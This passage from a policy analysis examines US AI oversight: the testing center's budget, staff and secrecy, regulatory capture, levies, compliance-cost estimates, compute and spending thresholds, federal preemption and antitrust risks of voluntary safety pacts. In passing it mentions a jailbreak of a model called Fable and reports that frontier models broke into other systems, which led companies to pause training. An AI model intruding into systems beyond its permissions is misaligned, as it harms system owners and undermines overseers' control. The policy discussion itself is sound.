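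CAISI has also become more secretive. According to ABC News, members of Congress began asking in August why it had suddenly stopped publishing AI safety reports. The center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, but the center has not published its findings on most of the American models it has tested.

Freedom of information requests are a slow remedy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. A lawsuit helped Protect Democracy get a response in 84 days, but the response was a refusal. It would be better to publish the procedure and its legal basis, keep the test questions and partners' names secret, and let congressional committees with security clearance read the rest.

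### Money, staff and computing power

A watchdog can also fail because it can't keep up with the industry. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget and roughly what the American institute had when it started. Nvidia's sales in early 2026 came to about $37 million an hour, more than three times CAISSI's budget for a year.

The three main testing bodies also differ in other ways. Unless marked otherwise, the figures below for pay, computing, British staff numbers and the EU budget date from 2024 and 2025.

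| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million (2026) | About $80 million (2026) | €46.5 million in starting funds, for all its work |
| Staff | "Tiny", in the Associated Press's description | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 (2026), many not working on safety |
| Pay for specialists | Federal limit of just under $200,000 | Up to about £145,000 | From about €4,000 a month |
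| Computing power | Partly on loan from developers (2026) | Priority access to national supercomputers | Hires outside evaluators, with about €9 million for contracts |

Leading developers have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares. A government can't match that pay, though the interesting work and sense of public service it offers do attract some people.

Even the best-equipped of the three has far less computing power than the companies. Isambard-AI, the most powerful of the British supercomputers, has 5,448 Nvidia processors and also serves many other researchers. The Colossus 1 site that Anthropic rents reportedly has about 40 times as many processors. Testing a model takes much less computing than training one, so UK AISI doesn't need to match a developer. But thorough tests of AI agents can involve thousands of long attempts at a task, and a watchdog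 that borrows a company's computers has to ask the company for more computing power to run more tests.

Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser and a critic of the current administration, blamed its erratic decisions in June partly on "no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS. CAISI did have people who could test Fable's safeguards. But with more staff, it might have given officials a clear understanding of the Fable jailbreak before they banned the model, instead of during the following 18 days.

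Low pay and scarce expertise also mean that people move between the companies and the government. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had run an alignment team at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI. Without such people, governments would know much less about frontier models, but an official who hopes to work for a company may be too lenient with it.

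Research on other agencies shows that officials sometimes favor their future employers, but not always. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and mostly found the opposite. Lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had tended to enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps because this showed off their skill. An AI tester who finds a flaw that the developer missed may likewise become more employable, so testers can have a career reason to be strict. A waiting period before taking a job with a company would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it would also discourage some good applicants.

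### Capture

Regulators can also end up serving the industry they oversee, which economists call capture. George Stigler set out the classic theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. They can do this because a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little to lose.

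A rule might be worth $100 million a year to each of six AI companies and cost 300 million Americans $2 a year each. The companies would gain what the public loses, $600 million a year. But each company can justify spending millions on lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to Congress over $2. Officials then hear mostly from the companies, and politicians learn that helping the companies brings donations while helping the public brings little thanks.

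Critics object that the theory overstates industry's influence. Between 1978 and 1980 Congress removed many of the rules that had protected American airlines and trucking companies from competition, despite opposition from much of both industries. Legislators have also passed strict pollution laws that industry fought. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, revised the theory in 1976. In his version, politicians balance industry's support against consumers' support, so industry rarely gets everything it wants.

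In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They said anyone alleging it should define the public interest, show that policy had moved away from it, and show that the industry had intended and caused the shift. They also noted that capture sometimes leads agencies to enforce too little rather than to keep out competitors. Weak enforcement is the more obvious worry about an AI watchdog.

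By this test, the case that AI companies have captured Washington is incomplete. They have had influence. Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord, and three leading developers were able to comment on the testing framework before its contents were public. Companies reportedly won permission to keep running ordinary comparison tests during development, but that change may not have harmed the public. A captured government also seems unlikely to have forced one of the industry's leaders to withdraw its best product. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, although a strong federal tester might also suit a company that wants fewer state laws.

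In a milder and more plausible form of capture, officials who get most of their information from developers may come to see problems as developers do, even if nobody lobbies them or offers them a job. Bringing in outside researchers and people whom AI might harm would help, but only if they could see enough of the evidence to disagree.

### What the remedies cost

A levy on developers would reduce CAISSI's dependence on yearly decisions by the White House and Congress. If the accord's six signatories paid equally for a center with UK AISI's budget, each would owe about $13 million a year. New York already plans to charge large developers for its new office. But companies that pay for a watchdog may expect something in return. When drug companies began paying fees to the Food and Drug Administration in the 1990s, the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and colleagues (2008)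 found that drugs it approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Any levy should therefore be fixed in law, with no promises about how quickly the center will work.

A fixed term could protect the director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, but only if the law also limited the president's reasons for firing the director. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early. This protection would give voters less control over a bad director. Courts might also reject it, because the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. That agency can sue and fine companies, so the protection might have a better chance at a center that only tests models and publishes results.

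Regular publication would make political interference easier to spot. Congress could require CAISSI to publish, within, say, 60 days of a model's release, either a summary of its findings or a signed statement explaining why it was withholding them. The highway safety agency publishes crash test results for cars, but it can buy the cars like any other customer. CAISSI can't do that with an unreleased model, and some developers might refuse access if they expected bad publicity. A legal right to test unreleased models would solve this. Until then, CAISSI could at least publish what it finds in models that anyone can buy.

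Someone also has to check the watchdog. Inspectors general investigate federal agencies from within, but Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office is in a stronger position because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. It could examine whether CAISSI treats rival companies alike and whether anyone has changed its conclusions. Its staff would need security clearances and technical help. A thorough review can also take a year, and by then developers will have replaced the models it covers.

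The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund outside evaluators. These evaluators could repeat some of CAISSI's tests while a model was still in use, but they would compete with CAISSI for the same few experts.

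## The free-market case against oversight, and the replies

Free-market critics expect AI regulation to do the public more harm than the accidents it prevents would, even if the regulator is well run. One of the most persistent is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. He champions "permissionless innovation", which the institute's *Weekend Interview* describes as the idea that society thrives when people don't need approval before they create something. He calls the opposite approach "mother, may I".

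In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) contrasted America's "try-first" philosophy with Europe's "regulate-first" one. He credited Congress with letting the internet be "born free" in the 1990s, and said this had made the United States the leader in almost every part of computing. According to Winter and Bullock's summary in *Radical Optionality*, he would still have the government enforce existing laws on AI companies, and help the industry regulate itself through nonbinding guidance, or "soft law".

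### Officials know less, and their rules age

One argument against oversight is that officials know less about a model than the engineers who work with it every day, and may have read only a summary of its tests. Thierer uses this argument mainly against state oversight, saying that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials.

Legislators can also write an early method into law just as engineers are moving on to a better one. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute made this objection to a draft of the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). He thought the draft put too much emphasis on making the model itself safe. Leading companies were already adding filters and real-time monitoring outside the model, and he concluded that the market was outpacing the law.

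The best reply to the first point is that governments can pass laws designed to help them learn. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say this is arguably the main task of a frontier AI law for now, because experts disagree about what the risks are and how to measure them. Officials need to know how to test a model if they want to prescribe the tests, but not if they only require its developer to publish the results. Thierer's argument is therefore much stronger against detailed technical rules than against disclosure requirements.

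Disclosure laws also become outdated more slowly, because a company that finds a better method can update its own safety framework, though it can use the same freedom to weaken the framework.

Medical devices offer some evidence for both sides. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, cite a study of American approvals, which found that the first device of a new kind took about a third longer than later ones. Regulators seem to slow down the most original products, but the delays shrank when they published clear, objective guidance.

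### What compliance costs a developer

Thierer quotes the line "paperwork favors the powerful". A company with a legal department can handle a new form, while a start-up may have to take an engineer off the product to fill it in. Vinals Musquera and Brennen, who are skeptical of the case against regulation, accept that some evidence supports this. One paper they cite covers 61 countries after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8 percent of their profits. Small technology companies lost more, and big IT providers had no significant decline.

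Estimates of the cost of complying with AI laws vary widely. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) examined a federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never finalized. It compared the official estimate with answers from three language models that he asked to act as compliance officers. He later used a similar method on the RAISE Act. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, using the strictest version then under negotiation. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects higher estimates for the EU AI Act as a whole.

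| Rule | Estimated cost | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule | 333 hours a year per company | The Commerce Department's total of 5,000 hours, split among 15 companies |
| The same | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Language models, asked by Rinehart |
| The same | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company |
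| RAISE Act, early draft | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Language models, asked by Rinehart |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2023 draft | About €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model, or 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment in it | The Future Society, from salaries and interviews |
| EU AI Act, for some systems and models | Up to €400,000, or up to 17 percent of development costs | Earlier estimates cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* |

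None of these figures is very reliable. Rinehart himself calls such estimates "heroic", and agreement among three chatbots would prove little. But official estimates aren't much better. He cites a federal review that found the government had understated one form's cost by as much as $270 million and overstated another's burden by more than 12 million hours. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it may have been more willing to believe a low figure. However, its estimate did assume San Francisco salaries, five extra staff for at least three months, and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first.

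The highest estimate of the work required by the RAISE Act, 2,810 hours, suggests a cost of $562,000 at a generous $200 an hour. That is 0.11 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, the threshold for the heavier duties in New York and California. For a start-up with $5 million in sales, it would be 11 percent. Thierer is therefore right that a rule that is trivial for one company can cripple another, but this is an argument for exempting small companies, which both states largely do. The real cost in New York should also be lower, because the draft Rinehart analyzed required regular outside audits and the final act doesn't. SB 53 is similar enough to the final act that the same rough figure can serve as an upper bound.

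A rule also adds little cost if companies already do what it requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* goes through a draft of the EU's code measure by measure and collects relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. A developer that already tests for dangerous abilities mainly has to pay for documenting those tests in the form the EU wants.

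The effect on small developers in Europe is harder to see. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, where many of them publish models, and found few explicit references to the AI Act. Most statements about compliance covered who was responsible, often the user, rather than how anyone had complied. Developers therefore don't appear to be overwhelmed by paperwork. But the study couldn't count people who decided not to publish a model at all, the group free-market critics worry about most.

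### The cost of waiting

Delay costs a frontier developer far more than paperwork. In the earlier example of a company with $24 billion in revenue, a month's wait cost $500 million, nearly 900 times the $562,000 above. The public also loses if a model that could speed up medical research arrives a month late. President Trump's promise not to stifle AI rests on this argument, since he says the technology will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, as Basu reported.

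But delay wastes time only if the product was already safe, and an accident can set an industry back much further than a month of tests. Even Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned". Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a developer wait for approval, so the argument about delay applies mainly to licensing proposals and the White House's existing informal reviews.

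Lost innovation is hard to measure because nobody can observe a product that a company never made. Economists have tried to estimate it by comparing companies that a rule covers with companies it doesn't, or the same market before and after a rule takes effect.

### French companies with 49 employees

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labor rules that take effect when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and meet other obligations. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and less reason to invent, since a successful invention usually makes a company grow.

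The economists first tested this by comparing companies of different sizes, and found that the share that innovated dropped sharply just below the threshold. Because companies of different sizes may differ in other ways, the economists then looked at what happened when demand suddenly rose in a company's export markets. Companies normally respond by innovating more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less.

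They then built a model of the whole economy to estimate the total effect. In their estimate, the rules work like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The welfare loss is equivalent to at least 2.2 percent of consumption. These effects are large for such ordinary rules, and they come mostly from larger companies innovating less.

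But when the economists separated patents by originality, they found that the rules discouraged minor inventions but not radical ones. A company that expects to cross the threshold would rather do so with a major invention. This is reassuring for frontier AI if developers behave the same way, though a works council is a very different burden from a safety test. The model also treats the rules as a tax, so it leaves out any injuries that the health and safety committees prevented.

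### Apps that disappeared after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent.

The loss of apps matters because developers can't tell in advance which ones will succeed, so when fewer people try, there are fewer hits as well as fewer bad apps. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Using a model of supply and demand, Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run, consumers would lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps.

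A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the decline was caused not by the law but by Google, which in 2018 was removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time. The decline began almost two months before the law took effect, with the loss of more than 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple's store was subject to the same law but had no comparable drop, and Apple had always removed old apps. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had eliminated a third of the world's apps.

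Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes, but thought they came too early or too late to explain the drop. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. Google's clear-out can't explain these answers, so the GDPR probably did deprive consumers of some apps, but far fewer than the headline figure suggests. The survey may miss some of the damage, since it reached only developers still in business.

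### Harm avoided

Both studies measure the losses that rules cause but not the value of their benefits. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, partly continuing an earlier trend, but they didn't estimate how much users valued the added privacy. Governments also leave out the value of benefits when they want to cut rules. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised businesses savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from simplifying EU laws on data, cybersecurity and AI. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called such estimates one-sided because negative effects could outweigh the savings.

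The benefit of AI safety laws is mostly the accidents they prevent, which nobody can count, but one can calculate how many a law would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose ten developers each spend $562,000 a year complying with a disclosure law, or $5.6 million in total. The law pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.56 percentage points. A mandatory one-month delay that cost each developer $500 million, or $5 billion in total, would have to prevent five such accidents.

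The second figure overstates the public's loss, because customers could use older models in the meantime and much of their spending would only be delayed. But the gap is so large that a person could reasonably support compulsory reporting but oppose compulsory waiting. Someone who thinks an accident could kill thousands will accept much longer waits.

### Losing research to China

Thierer warns that the United States is in what some call an "AI Cold War", and that confusing state laws would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot". Critics of regulation often point to Europe, which has strict technology laws, few giant technology companies and, by one estimate that Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite, only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

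Supporters of oversight reply that Europe has smaller venture capital markets and a different legal system in each country, which also make it harder for start-ups to grow. The timing also weakens the argument that regulation has held Europe back, since Europe had fallen behind in computing long before the AI Act took effect in 2024.

Moving elsewhere often doesn't help a company avoid these laws. The GDPR covers anyone who processes Europeans' personal data, wherever they are based. New York's law covers models that a company deploys in the state, so a developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply or give up its customers in New York. Few companies would give up so many customers to avoid filing some reports.

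A Chinese developer that doesn't sell in New York has no such duties, and it does gain if American companies slow down. How much it gains depends on the rule. A report that an American company files on the day of release gives a Chinese rival no extra time, while a six-month licensing process could give it a great deal. China also makes its own companies submit public chatbots to a security assessment before launch, which takes time even though it largely concerns political content.

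Some safety rules would help the United States compete. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own strong models. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China has a good reason to support strict security rules, even if those rules cost American companies money.

### Courts and customers

Free-market critics also argue that companies already have reason to be careful, because victims can sue and customers can leave. Thierer wants to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but would let them punish harmful uses under general laws. Courts have an advantage over regulators here because they deal with harm that has already occurred, so nobody has to guess in advance which possible dangers are real.

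Lawsuits work poorly for a catastrophe, which may leave victims with claims far larger than the company's assets. The Dispatch raises another problem with leaving safety to private bodies. Companies will join a private scheme only if the alternative, being sued, is unpleasant enough, so reforms that shield developers from lawsuits would weaken their reason to join. Governments that rely on private bodies might also stop trying to understand the technology, and be unprepared when they need to act.

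As for reputation, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules, but at least two of these cases are clear from the companies' own documents. OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safeguards in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

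Investors haven't obviously punished the companies. On the same day in September 2026 that The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed security warnings, the company was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. But the valuation might have been higher without the scandal, and both companies did pause some training after their models broke into other systems. Reputation has some effect, but it seems to work best just after an embarrassing incident, too late to prevent it.

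### Which companies a threshold catches

If the main danger of regulation is that it overburdens small companies, lawmakers can try to exempt them, most simply by setting a threshold. The EU applies its stricter duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set a threshold ten times higher, and add the revenue test for the heavier duties. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that California also counts the revenue of a company's affiliates, so a developer can't avoid the test by splitting itself up.

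Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest ignoring the model and looking at the company's spending. Their sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The five invented companies below show how much the choice matters:

| Company | Largest training run (operations) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | EU, stricter duties | California, basic duties | California, heavier duties | Spending rule |
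|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 5 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rich start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient developer | 5 × 10²⁵ | $800 million | $1.2 billion | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small laboratory | 2 × 10²⁵ | $5 million | $60 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Supermarket chain | None | $50 billion | $30 million | No | No | No | No |

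The most worrying case is a rich start-up that has trained a model well above the threshold and can easily afford a compliance team, but escapes California's heavier duties because it has hardly any customers yet and therefore little revenue. New York had planned to define large developers by computing power but switched to California's revenue test in the final act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The change made the two laws more consistent but left New York's with the same gap.

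Revenue alone would be a poor test, since it would also cover large supermarkets. Computing power is better at identifying companies that build AI, but as chips get cheaper, more and more companies will cross any fixed threshold. In late 2023, The Future Society counted only two private models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and none with more than 10²⁶.

The line can also miss dangerous models. Caputo (2025) explains that computing power was a good guide to a model's abilities while companies improved their models mainly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, because more computing power led to fairly predictable gains. Then developers found other methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.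 Models like it also improve when they run for longer on a question, which uses computing power after training has finished.

It isn't clear what computing should count toward a legal threshold. If a company uses one model to write training data for another, the law has to say whether the computing used to produce that data counts, and how to count training runs that fail and start again. Two states could answer differently, and a company might arrange its training to stay just under the threshold, as some French companies stay at 49 employees to avoid rules that apply at 50.

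### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover the whole company once it passes the spending threshold. American regulators already treat many banks and insurers this way. An AI model's safety depends on how its developer monitors and protects it, much as a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run. It makes sense to approve new drugs separately because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

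This approach covers dangers that a rule about models would miss. A spy on the staff could sabotage the company's safety systems, or the company could run hundreds of small models together, none of which crosses a threshold alone. The approach would also avoid the problems of regulating uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how a Texas bill from 2025 might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

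When they proposed it, their rule would have applied to perhaps five to ten American companies, few enough for a small watchdog to concentrate on. Legislators would also find spending easier to follow than training methods.

But part of their case against computing thresholds also applies to their own spending threshold. If developers keep finding cheaper ways to build powerful models, a company that spends $200 million a year may eventually build a dangerous one, and a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. They accept that lawmakers may have to adjust the figure, and that a law could combine several tests. A sensible combination might cover a company that meets either the spending test or a capability test, such as the government's benchmark for hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies have a reason not to look for dangerous results if finding one brings them under the law.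 The government would therefore have to run the capability test itself.

### One national rule

Companies have a fair complaint about having to satisfy many states at once. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, describes the choice as 50 competing sets of rules or a clear federal baseline. The Hoover Institution (2026) counted about 370 AI-related measures introduced in state legislatures this year.

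If each of the 50 states had its own version of a law that cost $562,000 to follow, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend $28 million, or 5.6 percent of its revenue, to comply with all of them. If all 50 had the same law, the company could send nearly the same documents to each state, and the total would be much closer to the cost of complying with one.

So far, the laws on frontier models are closer to the second case. Few of those 370 measures are likely to concern frontier developers, and ARI (2026) counted only three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks in August. In September 2025, Governor Hochul told Bloomberg that conflicting state rules weren't "a model for inspiring innovation", and she later had the RAISE Act brought closer to California's law.

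Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but a president can't do this by executive order. Trump's December 2025 order therefore works indirectly. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous ones. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets too.

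In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create federal rules and temporarily suspend certain state laws. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI released a blueprint for a federal law the same week. Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints. A single federal law would save all three companies money, and they may also hope that it will be milder than what the states would write.

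Thierer's proposal is more moderate than his slogans suggest. He would stop states from regulating frontier developers but let NIST and its testing center oversee the safety of their models, with more authority and money if Congress agrees. But if Congress cancels the state laws before it strengthens the center, which has $10 million a year and no power to demand anything, developers will have no binding safety duties in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until an equivalent federal one begins.

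### The market costs of voluntary schemes

Competitors who agree among themselves to be careful may break antitrust law, which is a problem for free-market supporters who prefer voluntary commitments to laws. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If six developers agreed to wait a month before every release, their customers would have to wait too, and a customer could sue.

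Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, rejecting its defense that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court had also held, in 1940, that oil companies couldn't excuse propping up gasoline prices by saying that federal officials had known and approved. Trump's signature on the accord would therefore probably not protect its signatories if they went beyond sharing information and agreed to hold back products.

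Companies that warn one another about software flaws face much less legal risk, since the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect them. Perversely, the agreements that would do most to slow a race carry the greatest legal risk. Congress could exempt safety agreements, with an official present to make sure that the companies didn't also discuss prices or ways to keep out newcomers. A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

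Early access also favors some companies over others. Ropes & Gray warns that the choice of "trusted partners" under Trump's June order may create a tiered market. Suppose two firms sell software that finds security flaws, and only one of them gets a new model six weeks early. It can improve its product and sign up customers while its competitor waits. The competitor may be just as trustworthy but unknown to officials in Washington.

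Giving a few defenders access first makes sense for security, since they can repair flaws before attackers find them. But the government hasn't published how it chooses them. ARI goes further, saying the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record shows only a few such interventions, but companies can't plan around even a few if they don't know what caused them.

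Vinals Musquera and Brennen found mixed evidence that regulation reduces innovation, and much more consistent evidence that uncertainty about the rules does. Companies put off investments when they can't tell what the government will do, and small companies suffer most because they have less money to get through the delay. On that evidence, a free-market critic has more reason to object to the federal government's unpublished reviews than to a published California law.
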